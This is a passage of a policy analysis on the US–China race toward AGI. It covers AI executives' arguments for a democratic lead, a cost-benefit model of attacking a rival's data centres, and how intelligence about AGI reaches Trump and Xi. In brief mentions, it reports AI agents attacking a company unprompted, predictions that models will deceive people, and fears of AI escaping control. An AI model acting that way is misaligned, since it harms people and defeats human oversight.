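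He would have several reasons not to say publicly that American AI could bring down the Party. It would mean admitting that China was losing, and it might frighten the investors and officials he wants to mobilise. It would also warn Washington to protect its data centres, which would make covert sabotage harder. He may discuss the subject only in private. Toner is similarly cautious about what leaders privately think, saying that they do not want to emphasise the newest developments to outsiders "and perhaps in their own thinking as well".

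Chinese leaders do regard Taiwan as worth a war, and they speak plainly about it. According to The Business Times, Xi made his most explicit call yet for Trump to "oppose" Taiwanese independence during the same visit to Washington in which he asked for cooperation on AI. Xi made no comparable demand about AGI in his public remarks, so he was not using them to deter an American project.

Chan's signs of a race also do not settle whether Chinese leaders fear American AGI. A leader who feared it but thought China could not win the race might see no point in seizing data centres or hoarding chips. He might prefer to expand the nuclear arsenal or prepare cyberattacks on American laboratories. Both would be compatible with the calm Chan describes.

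Beijing's position on Taiwan is also decades old, while AI is changing quickly and the Party can be slow to respond in public. ChinaTalk points out that the April 2025 session came almost two and a half years after the release of ChatGPT, though it may instead have been a response to DeepSeek's success about three months earlier. If the Party does take two and a half years to respond, a change of mind that began with the American models of 2026 might not appear in a Politburo readout until 2028 or 2029.

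## AI company leaders' case for democratic dominance and its effect

Since 2024, several AI executives and investors have written essays arguing that democracies, led by the United States, must build the most powerful AI first and keep China well behind. Most of these writers would make a great deal of money if governments took their advice. A Chinese official looking for signs that American AI endangers the Communist Party would find more of them in such essays than in American presidents' speeches.

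### The case for a democratic lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the most alarming version of the case in June 2024. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, he argues that the free world's survival is at stake because superintelligence could compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. He compares this to the 1991 Gulf War, when an American-led coalition with technology 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's destroyed the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war and lost only 292 troops. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive, and that a few months might be enough during an intelligence explosion.

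Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so the Gulf War is weak evidence about a war between the United States and China. Aschenbrenner also argues that superintelligence would defeat nuclear deterrence by using better sensors to find submarines and millions of mouse-sized drones to sabotage weapons behind enemy lines. He offers scenarios rather than calculations, and Fearon and Winter-Levy dispute claims of this kind.

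He wants the government to make AI laboratories much more secure, keep the largest data centres in the United States and have the companies work with the military and intelligence agencies. According to a course page from Aalborg University, OpenAI fired him in April 2024 after he raised security concerns, and he then founded an AI investment fund that manages over $1.5 billion. The fund gives him a financial interest in optimism about AI, but someone who sincerely believed his forecasts might well have founded one too.

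A month later, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a milder case in the *Washington Post* article *Who Will Control the Future of AI?* He wrote that the future of AI would be either democratic or authoritarian. If authoritarian governments took the lead, he expected them to develop new cyberweapons and ways of spying, and to force companies to hand over user data. He asked for better security, clear rules on exports and foreign investment, new international institutions, and many more data centres and power plants, which OpenAI needed regardless of what China did.

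In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed an "entente", in which a coalition of democracies would build powerful AI quickly and deny chips to its adversaries. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* quotes his aim of "robust military superiority" and his offer to share AI's benefits with countries that backed the coalition's efforts to promote democracy. Amodei hoped that the coalition's adversaries would eventually prefer giving up the competition to fighting a superior opponent. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, the physicist Max Tegmark calls this strategy fundamentally flawed and contrary to American security interests, because he expects a race to AGI to end with nobody in control of the AGI.

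After DeepSeek's success in January 2025, Amodei argued that chip controls would largely determine whether the world had one AI superpower or two. He thought the United States might turn a temporary lead into a lasting one. Axios reports that he also described DeepSeek, a competitor of Anthropic, as "beholden to an authoritarian government". The Decoder notes that critics accuse Anthropic of stoking fear to limit competition, while others point to its $200 million Pentagon contract.

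In its March 2025 submission to the White House, OpenAI contrasted "democratic AI" with the Chinese Communist Party's authoritarian version and warned that the American lead was narrowing. The company asked for relief from state AI laws, faster construction of data centres, more government use of AI, and an export policy that would win customers abroad. OpenAI, which was fighting copyright lawsuits at the time, also asked for the right to train models on copyrighted works. It argued that the race would effectively be over if Chinese developers could use such data and American ones could not. That same month, its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, described the prize in commercial terms, telling an Axios event that the winner would build "the AI rails for the world". A separate, less commercial OpenAI paper on statecraft places AI alongside cybersecurity and outer space as a geopolitical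 concern, partly because AI could improve governments' strategic planning.

Anthropic's *2028*, published in May 2026, is the most detailed company statement. It argues that AI could free authoritarian rulers from depending on human enforcers and shift the military balance in China's favour. Anthropic asks Washington to stop chip smuggling and close the loopholes that let Chinese companies use restricted chips in foreign data centres. It also wants action against distillation (training a model on the outputs of a rival's model) and support for exports of American AI. The aim is a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. These measures would also help Anthropic against its Chinese competitors.

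Unlike Aschenbrenner, Anthropic doesn't think either side can win the race for good, so its argument implies a lower V in the opening inequality. But it also claims that a government could use a new military capability within weeks of a model acquiring it. That is plausible for finding software vulnerabilities, which Anthropic's Mythos model can already do, but much less so for drone swarms, which need factories and trained units. If Fearon and Mueller are right that armed forces take years to absorb new technology, a 12-month lead might end before its holder could exploit it in most kinds of war.

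In August 2026, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta published an essay, *The Future Is for Everyone*. Rendall and colleagues quote its support for "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". Amodei also wants to slow rivals. But in 2024, when Meta was giving away its best models, Zuckerberg argued that closing them to keep them from China would fail and would only hurt the United States and its allies. Meta plans to invest at least $600 billion by 2028, which gives it a strong interest in policies that speed up American construction.

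### Selling chips to the rival

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, also wants the United States to win, but he favours selling more chips to China. In May 2025 he called American export controls a failure and said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 to 50 per cent. He argued that Chinese developers who could not buy American chips would build on Huawei's instead, and might then spread Huawei's technology around the world. In November he told the *Financial Times* that China was going to win the AI race, but later softened this, saying China was "nanoseconds behind" the United States.

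Huang has played down the military danger, saying China's armed forces would not rely on American chips that Washington could cut off. He also has the clearest commercial interest, since he put the Chinese market at about $50 billion a year. Phenomenal World (2025) describes a wider shift in which American technology companies reached the limits of what they could earn under the controls and looked abroad for sales. It adds that the restrictions spurred Chinese innovation at least as much as they contained it.

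Amodei has compared selling advanced chips to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. He and Huang disagree mostly about what AI is. If a year's lead could decide the military balance, selling the chips, as Huang favors, is reckless. If AI is a very large industry, it matters more whose chips the world builds on, and losing some of the lead is acceptable. Both men can say that America must win the race, so an official who says it could agree with either of them.

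### The call for a slower pace

In January 2026, Amodei still thought that slowing AI substantially was untenable because authoritarian countries would keep going. Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI's fast-coming changes* reports that he wanted democracies to outpace autocracies while taking care to avoid catastrophe. In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* described chip controls and transparency laws as measures that had kept options open while the risks were unclear. He now wanted mandatory testing of the most powerful models and for the government to be able to block any that failed.

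By September, Amodei wanted the whole industry to slow down so that work on preventing harm could catch up with what AI could do (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* gives his two reasons: AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face without being told to. He warned that within six to 12 months, more capable agents could cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

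Under his plan, each company would first give outside evaluators the same access that employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and finally their governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian governments. Altman agreed that the industry needed to slow down. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also supported the proposal.

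Amodei still wanted democracies to lead. He said that slowing down might provide "an extra year or two" for safety work, but Tuquero's experts mostly measured the American lead in months. A country that is seven months ahead and pauses for a year ends up five months behind, unless its rival slows down too. Amodei therefore asked in the same essay for tighter chip controls and protection against model theft. In 2024, Aschenbrenner had similarly argued for a lead large enough that the United States could "cash in" part of it for safety.

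Sceptics noted that Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public. A slower race could also protect the companies already in front, although they would lose sales of better models. In *The Race to What?*, Stefan Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States cannot stop while China continues, but says that Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. He asks how a slightly better model would lead to military domination when energy, manufacturing and alliances also matter, and why the United States should expect to control an AI powerful enough to make those factors irrelevant.

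### Requests compared with government acts

Government policy has often moved in the direction companies wanted, but companies also ask for things a government already favours. The table compares some of their requests with what followed.

| Request | What followed | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, March 2025: relief from state AI laws | The AI Action Plan discouraged such laws, and Trump ordered legal challenges to them in December | The administration already favoured deregulation |
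| OpenAI, March 2025: faster construction of data centres | The Action Plan promised faster permits | Biden had ordered similar help in January 2025 |
| Anthropic, spring 2025: keep Biden's worldwide limits on chip exports | The administration withdrew them in May | – |
| Nvidia, 2025: more sales to China | The administration reversed its ban on one chip in July and later allowed a better one | It wanted a share of the revenue and calmer relations with Beijing |
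| Amodei, September 2026: slow the development of AI | Trump brushed the idea aside | – |

The clearest sign of influence is Nvidia's success, because the administration changed its mind soon after Huang met Trump. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose Nvidia's lobbying raised the chance of the government allowing the sales from 10 to 40 per cent. If the sales then go ahead, there is a 75 per cent chance that the lobbying made the difference (0.3 / 0.4). If lobbying instead raised a policy's chance of adoption from 80 to 90 per cent, the figure would be only 11 per cent (0.1 / 0.9). Most of OpenAI's successes probably resemble the second case, so a long list of granted requests can be weak evidence of influence.

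The wording of government documents is also a poor guide to the companies' influence. An order that Trump signed in January 2025 had already made it American policy to "sustain and enhance" the country's global dominance in AI, and OpenAI wrote its March submission in response to a request for ideas that followed from the order. The company may have borrowed its language from the White House. Anthropic likewise asks the administration to "continue its efforts" to promote American AI abroad, which was already its policy.

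Amodei's call to slow down is a useful test of company leaders' influence, because many of the same people had earlier made a different request. Companies had found a willing audience when they asked for faster construction and lighter rules. Chen reports in *China state newspaper blasts Anthropics calls to slow AI as Cold War tactic* that when Amodei and Altman asked for a slower pace, Trump said that "very negative forces" were exaggerating the danger. He repeated that whoever won AI would win, so he accepted the industry's talk of a race more readily than its warnings.

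Company leaders do not always warn presidents about the danger of China winning the AI race. At Trump's dinner for technology executives in September 2025, Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD said they were "all in" on making sure that America won, and Sergey Brin of Google called AI a global race. But in The American Presidency Project's transcript, none of the executives who spoke before the reporters' questions mentioned China. They mostly thanked Trump for his support and talked about investment. They may say more in private, without cameras present.

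The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of large technology companies, sees the main effect in domestic policy. Its *US-China AI Race* argues that industry and national security figures use the supposed race to resist competition and privacy rules and to win state support. Its *AI Arms Race 2.0* adds that merging economic and security goals helps American companies win the patronage of other governments. On this account, fear of China mostly leads to subsidies and looser regulation, neither of which requires anyone to consider war.

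In April 2026, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge, Yi-Ling Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim released *When the Chips Are Down*, a study of technology companies and executives as power brokers in the "AI race". Rendall and colleagues cite it to support their claim that much of the lobbying for a race comes from the technology industry. They also draw on it to argue that racing makes it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety, and encourages secrecy that limits public debate. Evidence about who lobbies for a race does not by itself establish what officials would have done without that lobbying.

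Ó hÉigeartaigh has made a stronger claim elsewhere, that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He argues in *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* that China prioritizes long-term development. The word "almost" is needed because Beijing's 2017 plan to lead the world in AI gave American advocates much of their material. Rendall and colleagues think some promoters sincerely believe the story while others may be inflating it. They compare the industry to earlier interest groups that had privileged information and exaggerated foreign threats. They also note that Washington's repeated loosening of chip controls is hard to reconcile with a consistent policy of racing.

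### From fear to force

These writers' proposals would reduce q, the chance that China gets far enough ahead to do serious harm, and none of them asks the American government to attack Chinese data centres. But to win support for the proposals, the writers argue that a Chinese lead would be disastrous, and an official who accepts this may still believe it after the proposals have failed.

Suppose an official puts V, the loss to the United States from a Chinese success, at 100, and chip controls and investment keep q at 0.2. If an attack would remove 80 per cent of the danger, its benefit is 0.2 × 0.8 × 100, or 16, well below the threshold of 30 used in the opening example. If the controls then fail and q rises to 0.6, the benefit rises to 48 and the attack passes the test. An official who put V at 40, expecting only lost markets and prestige, would still reject the attack at that higher q,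 because the benefit would be 19.2. Advocacy that raises V may therefore have little visible effect on support for force while the United States is ahead, but a large effect if it falls behind.

At least one executive has gone from asking for a faster race to discussing sabotage. In January 2025, Alexandr Wang's company Scale AI bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that America must win the "AI war". Two months later, Wang and his co-authors published the MAIM proposal. Scale AI sold data services to the government, so the advertisement served its business. The company had a less obvious interest in a scheme that could make large AI projects targets, which is some reason to think Wang believed the argument.

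In a footnote, Aschenbrenner also predicts a "big incentive" to disable an enemy's superintelligence data centres before the enemy gets too far ahead to be stopped. He describes this as a danger rather than a recommendation, but any government that accepts his premises has the incentive. *Against Aschenbrenner* argues that his writing is "performative", meaning that describing AI as a struggle for national survival makes the dangerous world he describes more likely. This is plausible, although events such as a cyberattack or a Chinese breakthrough could persuade officials of the same view even if they had never read him.

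The 2026 calls to slow down partly weaken the case for an attack. Amodei and Altman are now telling governments that AI could also escape the control of the companies that build it, and a leader who believes this has a reason to seek common limits. The same belief could also make a Chinese project look more dangerous, because Beijing might lose control of it. The leader's reaction may depend on whether they expect China to keep to an agreement. Amodei told CBS News that his "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China refused to slow down.

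### The same words in Beijing

Dubach's *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* quotes a 2024 interview in which Aschenbrenner said that AI would decide "whether the CCP survives". Amodei wrote in *Machines of Loving Grace* that a durable democratic lead might bring an "eternal 1991". He meant this as a hopeful picture of democratic dominance, but the Soviet Union also collapsed in 1991, and Xi has often cited the fall of its Communist Party as a warning. A Chinese official may therefore see a plan for regime change in what an American reader takes as a promise of peace.

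Attempts at reassurance can fail for similar reasons. Anthropic says it deeply respects the Chinese people and that its concern is with the Party's power, but Chinese leaders regard any attempt to separate the people from the Party as itself hostile. Aschenbrenner would offer China a deal, with a guarantee of non-interference and a share of AI's peaceful benefits, but only once it was clear that the United States would win. He hopes this would prevent a "last-ditch" attempt at sabotage. But by then Washington would have little need to keep its word, and Beijing would be about to lose its chance to act. Rendall and colleagues object that he seems to assume China would not start a preventive war before then.

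The essays could also change how a Chinese official answers Patell and Guest's three questions, which ask whether a decisive American advantage is possible, likely and open to abuse. An official who gives each a 50% chance, conditional on the ones before it, has a q of 0.125. If the essays raise those estimates to 0.6, 0.7 and 0.6, q roughly doubles to about 0.25 without any change in American laboratories. Chinese officials could discount the essays as sales talk, but analysts who treat companies' abilities as part of American state power would find that harder to do.

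Beijing's public reaction to Amodei's September essay was angry but did not suggest fear for the Party's survival. Chen reports that an editorial in the state-backed *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War playbook". The editorial accused Amodei of trying to hold back Chinese AI, preserve an American monopoly and exclude China from decisions about how the world governs AI. These complaints are about primacy and prosperity. The editorial also argued that excluding China would increase the risk of losing control of AI. Alberto mistakenly attributes the "playbook" remark to Xi, which would make a newspaper's opinion look like evidence of what China's leader thinks.

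China's commerce ministry also responded. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) connects the dispute to the essay's requests that Washington stop sales of powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China and crack down on smuggling and remote access. Beijing could therefore read Amodei's call for restraint as a plan in which American companies would slow down by choice and Chinese companies would slow down because they lacked chips.

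Such controls may provoke a response well before any leader considers bombing a data centre. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* predicts that a cornered China would look for leverage over the United States, possibly in the Taiwan Strait. A crisis there could lead to war even if neither president had judged the other's AGI worth fighting over.

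## How beliefs about AGI reach heads of state

To assess a rival's AI project, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping each depend on people who test models, interpret intelligence and decide what deserves the leader's time. A mistake by any of these people could raise or lower the leader's estimate of the danger (q in the opening inequality), even if the rival has done nothing new.

### Testing and intelligence in Washington

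Most American technical evidence starts with the companies, which test their own models before release. A small Commerce Department centre also tests models. It recently took the name Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), to match Trump's new word for AI. According to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and it has no permanent head. The administration hired a director in April and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The centre has also stopped publishing its research.

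Two former officials told the news agency anonymously that CAISSI staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Reporting there could get their findings to the president sooner and win the centre more money. But critics fear that staff will tone down results the technology industry dislikes.

Even a well-funded centre could not tell a president much about a secret Chinese project. CAISI can test Chinese models that anyone can download, as it did with DeepSeek's in 2025, but not models a company keeps private. Testing AI agents is hard even with full access. Sayash Kapoor, who studies AI evaluation, told the Associated Press that a tester who checks only whether an agent booked the right flight may miss a huge mistake the agent made along the way. Such a test could make a system look closer to AGI than it is.

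The intelligence agencies would therefore have to judge how advanced a hidden project was. Jay Clayton has led them since 3 August 2026 as Director of National Intelligence, the president's principal intelligence adviser. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* describes a career in corporate law, financial regulation and criminal prosecution. He helped set up his law firm's cybersecurity practice but has never worked as an AI researcher or technology executive, so he would depend on his analysts for technical judgement.

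The agencies' assessments also go to the National Security Council, where the president's senior advisers discuss foreign and military policy. Marco Rubio runs the council's staff as national security adviser and is also secretary of state. If he doubted a report about Chinese AI, there would be no separate secretary of state who might give the president a second opinion.

### The Super Intelligence Force

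On 4 October 2026, Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists the task force's other leaders as Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, head of the federal personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff. Their job is to coordinate federal work on AI, keep the United States ahead, and consult companies, consumers and religious groups.

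The group's wider membership includes Vice President JD Vance, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*, which relays a *Wall Street Journal* report. David Sacks and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, advise from outside. The group therefore already includes many of the people Trump would consult about attacking a Chinese project.

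However, their current assignment is mostly about other dangers. The task force's charter, adopted on 15 October, gave it 120 days, until about 12 February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities and the government's role. Gold's *White House's AI task force gets to work* (2026) reports that the task force asked the president's science and technology council to study cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and the control and accountability of models. These three subjects do not include how close China is to AGI. Clayton could still ask his agencies about that, and Congress told the Pentagon in December 2025 to study rivals' progress, but the task force could finish its report without an answer.

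Trump's "Super Intelligence Force" seems to have modest powers. El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* noted on 5 October that Trump had not said what authority it would have. Its charter leaves industry mainly responsible for managing AI's risks, and Gold's *The national intelligence chief steering AI* (2026) reports that the group is concentrating on what can be done under existing law. Public accounts mention no staff or budget of its own, and its four leaders all have other government jobs, so it probably borrows people from their agencies.

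Clayton took the job with a firm view of the competition, telling the *Wall Street Journal* that "the risk of not being first is high", particularly because of America's adversaries. Népszava's *Trump megnevezte a Fehér Ház AI-főnökét* reports that he also told CNBC that no American should think halting development was a good strategy. Given these views, he might take early evidence of a Chinese lead very seriously, but he has not said publicly how he would advise the president to respond.

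### Other routes to the president

Trump's first two AI advisers have left their White House posts. Sacks left in March 2026, saying his 130 days as a temporary government employee had run out (The Block, *Patrick Witt exits White House crypto role as Clarity Act stalls*, 2026). Sriram Krishnan left at the end of June to start an outside institution on AI policy, as Constantin's *Trump's top AI adviser Sriram Krishnan is stepping down* (2026) had reported he would. But Sacks, who in 2025 dismissed predictions of a rapid take-off, co-chairs the science council that is preparing the Force's study of risks, so he will help decide what the Force hears about dangerous AI in 2027.

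| Post | Holder in late 2026 | Change during 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence director and "AI czar" | Jay Clayton | Became intelligence director in August and AI czar in October |
| National security adviser | Marco Rubio | None reported |
| White House chief of staff | Stephen Miller | Had replaced Susie Wiles by November |
| National cyber director | Kirsten Davies, incoming | Succeeds Sean Cairncross, removed in November |
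| Director of CAISSI | No permanent holder | Two directors left |

Company heads can bypass all of these officials. Several, including Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang, had lunch with Trump at the White House on 29 September, according to Gulf News' *Trump unveils ‘Super Intelligence Force’ as US races ahead in AI*. A *Wall Street Journal* article, which Hindustan Times published as *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*, describes Huang, who has since left Nvidia, as a close associate of Trump and a top adviser on AI policy. An executive in that position could tell the president that China was about to overtake the United States, or that it was far from doing so, before any agency had checked the claim.

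### Warnings that got through in 2026

The best test of the American route so far came in the spring, when Anthropic's Mythos model proved capable of carrying out cyberattacks. Cairncross helped lead the government's response, working closely with Rubio and, later in the year, Clayton. In May, Trump postponed an executive order on AI because he did not want to endanger the American lead, but in June he issued one meant to give the government a better view of models before their release. The technical warning thus led to a formal response within about three months, despite the president's reluctance.

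By November, people outside government could see the effects too, as banks, airlines and federal agencies had outages while installing patches for software flaws that AI had found. Cairncross lost his job that month, and a person familiar with the change told the *Journal* that Trump thought he lacked the credentials.

Mythos was unusually easy to warn about because an American company built the model, chose to disclose the danger and could demonstrate it. A Chinese laboratory would have good reasons to hide a similar discovery, and American intelligence officers might have nothing to show the president except intercepted messages or a source's account.

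Companies have also reported AI discoveries in cryptography, the mathematics that protects banking and military communications. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that members of the Force met six AI companies on 3 December and repeated the government's assessment that these discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat". The White House announced only that the officials and the companies had both repeated the assessment, so outsiders cannot tell how much it rests on the government's own analysis.

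Warnings from eminent people seem to have had less effect on the White House. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research helped create modern AI, privately briefed members of Congress in 2026. Those members can question Clayton or pass on what they heard, but they do not decide whether the president orders an attack. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027 and will be able to press the administration harder, though Trump may find it easier to dismiss warnings from political opponents.

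Sam Altman and Dario Amodei briefed the UN Security Council on 23 September. The United States and China both have permanent seats there, so their briefing could reach both governments, though probably as a diplomat's summary. Three days later, Trump publicly ruled out slowing AI development.

A relatively unknown Anthropic engineer may have had more influence. The Associated Press reports that Trump made a series of policy changes after the engineer resigned in September and warned about the dangers of AI. That sequence doesn't prove that the engineer changed Trump's mind, because news of AI agents attacking real companies was spreading at the same time and voters were already turning against AI.

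These episodes show that Trump will respond to a danger from AI when it becomes public and politically damaging, while rejecting limits on development. None of them involved a warning that China was close to AGI. A secret report about a Chinese laboratory would put much less public pressure on him, but it would fit his view of AI as a contest between countries.

### Who advises Xi

Much less is known about how evidence reaches Xi. Public records show some of the people and institutions he could hear from, but rarely what anyone told him about American AI.

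| Channel | What is documented | What outsiders infer |
|---|---|---|
| Central Science and Technology Commission | The Party created it in 2023 to direct science policy | It selects the technical advice that Xi receives |
| Ministries | They draft AI policy, and the Ministry of State Security gathers foreign intelligence | They assess American progress towards AGI for Xi |
| Elite scientists | Xi has praised Andrew Yao in a letter, and Xue Lan has lectured at three Politburo sessions | Their warnings have influenced Xi |
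| Internal reports | Officials and state media write confidential reports for leaders | Some discuss an American AGI |
| Company founders | Xi met a group of private entrepreneurs in February 2025 | They advise him on how close AGI is |

Chinese state media have identified Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang as the commission's head. Ding has at least heard the argument that an AI race is dangerous. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes his warning at Davos in January 2025 that "reckless competition" could become a "gray rhino", a large and obvious danger that people ignore. However, he was addressing foreigners and may have put it differently to Xi.

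Yao is a leading computer scientist at Tsinghua University. He, Xue and the scientist Zeng Yi help lead China's AI safety association. MIRI, an American group that campaigns against building superintelligence, quotes Yao's prediction that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people" and notes that he has called for attention to existential risks. MIRI was collecting statements that suggest China would cooperate, so its selection is weak evidence of how common such views are among Chinese advisers.

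ChinaTalk argues that the ideas of Yao and Xue have reached the top of the Party. At the April 2025 Politburo session, Xi called for early warning of AI risks in language resembling that of documents the safety association had recently circulated in Paris. He also called AI a potential "international public good", and a report led by Xue had earlier described AI safety as a "global public good". But ChinaTalk acknowledges that Xi was mostly talking about spreading AI's benefits rather than safety. The influence could also run the other way, because officials choose lecturers who suit Xi's priorities and the association has good reason to write in terms the Party already likes.

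Yao's published warnings are also about losing control of AI, not about the United States. The Ministry of State Security and military intelligence would be more likely to tell Xi that an American company was close to AGI, but no public record shows what they have told him.

The meeting with entrepreneurs is similarly hard to interpret. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, attended, but Xinhua did not name him as a speaker. Xi may have questioned him privately, or may just have wanted the country to see them together.

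### How a message changes on the way up

Officials who fear for their jobs may change a message before it reaches the leader. In Washington, an analyst who reports that China has pulled ahead contradicts the president's boast of a large American lead. In Beijing, reporting an American breakthrough may imply that Xi's technology policy has failed. Chinese officers have particular reason to be careful after the recent purges of generals. But officials could also be punished for failing to warn of a real danger, so fear may lead some to stay silent and others to exaggerate.

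Frequent turnover makes such distortions harder to catch. Clayton had been intelligence director for only two months when he took on AI policy as well. A new official may not know which analysts have been right before, or that a frightening claim has already proved false.

Secrecy limits how much outsiders can check. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice told the Associated Press that appointing Clayton and Michael helps the administration present model safety as a national security matter requiring secrecy. If the evidence about a Chinese project is classified, most of the researchers best able to spot a technical mistake will never see it.

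Several agencies may also pass on the same information as if it were new. The Justice Department announced a separate AI task force on 5 November. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* explains that the task force is the department's main contact with Clayton's group, includes the FBI and covers misuse of AI by foreign states. A single informant's claim about a Chinese laboratory could reach Clayton from both the FBI and his own agencies, and he might mistake the second report for confirmation.

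Suppose the president puts the chance of a dangerous Chinese project at 10 per cent. He then receives an alarming report. His agencies would produce such a report 80 per cent of the time if the danger were real and 20 per cent if it were not, so his estimate should rise to about 31 per cent. A second, independent report of the same quality would raise it to 64 per cent, but one that only repeats the first should leave it at 31 per cent. In the opening example, bombing the project is worthwhile only if the chance of danger is above 37.5 per cent, so a president who counts the same report twice could order an attack that the evidence does not justify.

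Trump's new name for AI, "super intelligence", could also cause a false alarm. His order of 29 September gives the term the existing legal definition of AI until his science adviser proposes a new one. China already has super intelligence under the existing definition, and a hurried reader might mistake a report of this for news of a breakthrough.

Advisers' financial interests could bias their advice in either direction. Clayton once chaired the investment firm Apollo, which has invested billions of dollars in AI and digital infrastructure, and Sacks is a venture capitalist. People with such backgrounds may readily believe that AI will transform the economy. But a war with China could destroy the value of AI investments, especially if it cut off chips from Taiwan. An investor might therefore describe AI as hugely important while playing down any danger that would justify an attack. A past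 job at an investment firm is also weaker evidence of bias than a current financial stake.

Distrust of experts is also selective. Bessent has called some existential warnings about AI exaggerated, according to NDTV Profit's *Trump Names US Intelligence Chief Clayton As AI Czar*, and Trump calls the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax. Neither man has shown the same scepticism about competition with China. Trump might therefore dismiss an adviser who told him that scientists feared a Chinese AGI, but listen closely to one who told him that China was about to beat America.

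### How quickly a leader could be convinced

Trump could come to believe within days that China was close to AGI. Clayton controls the intelligence reporting and leads the AI task force, so he could present the evidence and recommend a response at the same meeting. If Rubio and an executive whom Trump trusted agreed, few others would be likely to object. Without a dramatic event or a united group of advisers, Trump could take months to reach that belief or never reach it, because he has said so often that America is far ahead.

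Xi might also change his mind after a single intelligence briefing, although outsiders would probably learn of it much later. The Politburo held its first session on AI about two and a half years after AlphaGo beat a champion Go player, and its second about as long after ChatGPT's release. The Party is no faster at turning a session into policy. According to ChinaTalk, the Politburo studied blockchain in 2019, and ministry guidance quoting that session appeared in 2021. These delays show how long the Party takes to announce or act on a view, which may be much longer than Xi takes to form one.

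Reassuring either leader would probably take longer than alarming him, because one stolen document might suggest that a secret project exists, but no single document can prove that none does. In Washington, Sacks is well placed to dispute a claim that China is about to achieve a rapid take-off, given his access and stated views, and Rubio could insist that other agencies check the evidence. CAISI's specialists might know more about the technology than Sacks or Rubio, but someone would need to bring them into the discussion.

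In Beijing, Ding has the rank to raise doubts with Xi, and Yao has the scientific standing to explain why a claimed breakthrough might not lead to a decisive advantage. It is unclear whether Yao could get a meeting with Xi in an emergency. Xi's advisers may also be reluctant to contradict him once he has decided the threat is real.

The rival's leader could try to explain, but would have an obvious reason to lie. Trump and Xi agreed in September to set up a channel for AI incidents, which might help if one government mistook an accident for an attack. But a few days later Trump said he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI, according to *Trump names intelligence chief Clayton as AI czar*. A denial from Beijing would persuade him only if American experts could verify it, and that takes time. The Force has 120 days for its general report on AI. If advisers told Trump that waiting a month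 would make an attack much less effective, he would have to decide long before a review of that length was finished.

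## What governments have done

Outsiders cannot read the reports that reach Trump or Xi, but they can see much of what the two governments do. A government that expected a rival's AGI to end its independence would probably do most of the following:

- deny the rival advanced chips and essential materials, even at great cost to its own companies;
- acquire as much computing power as it could for itself;
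- pay for AGI research or take over the companies doing it;
- protect those companies' models from the best foreign spies;
- warn the rival that it would stop the project by force;
- seek limits on the most advanced work, with inspections to enforce them.

As of early December 2026, the public record shows an inconsistent American effort at the first and little clear sign that either government has tried the others.

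### American chip sales to China

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in 2022. In December 2025, after meeting Xi, Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) sets out the terms of the rule that followed in January. Officials would judge each application on its merits instead of presuming refusal. Sales could not reduce the supply to American customers or exceed half of what those customers received. Buyers had to screen their own customers, an independent tester in the United States had to check the chips, and the government would collect a 25 per cent tariff. Nvidia still could not sell its newer Blackwell chips to China.

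On 19 November 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee released licensing records for the first six months of the policy. Companies had asked to ship 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips, and the Commerce Department approved 879,000, about a quarter (The Straits Times, *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China*, 2026). Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD accounted for 272,000 of these, or 31 per cent, although the Pentagon lists all four as companies with military backing. Chris McGuire, a former US official, called that share "astonishing" (Outlook India, *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*, 2026).

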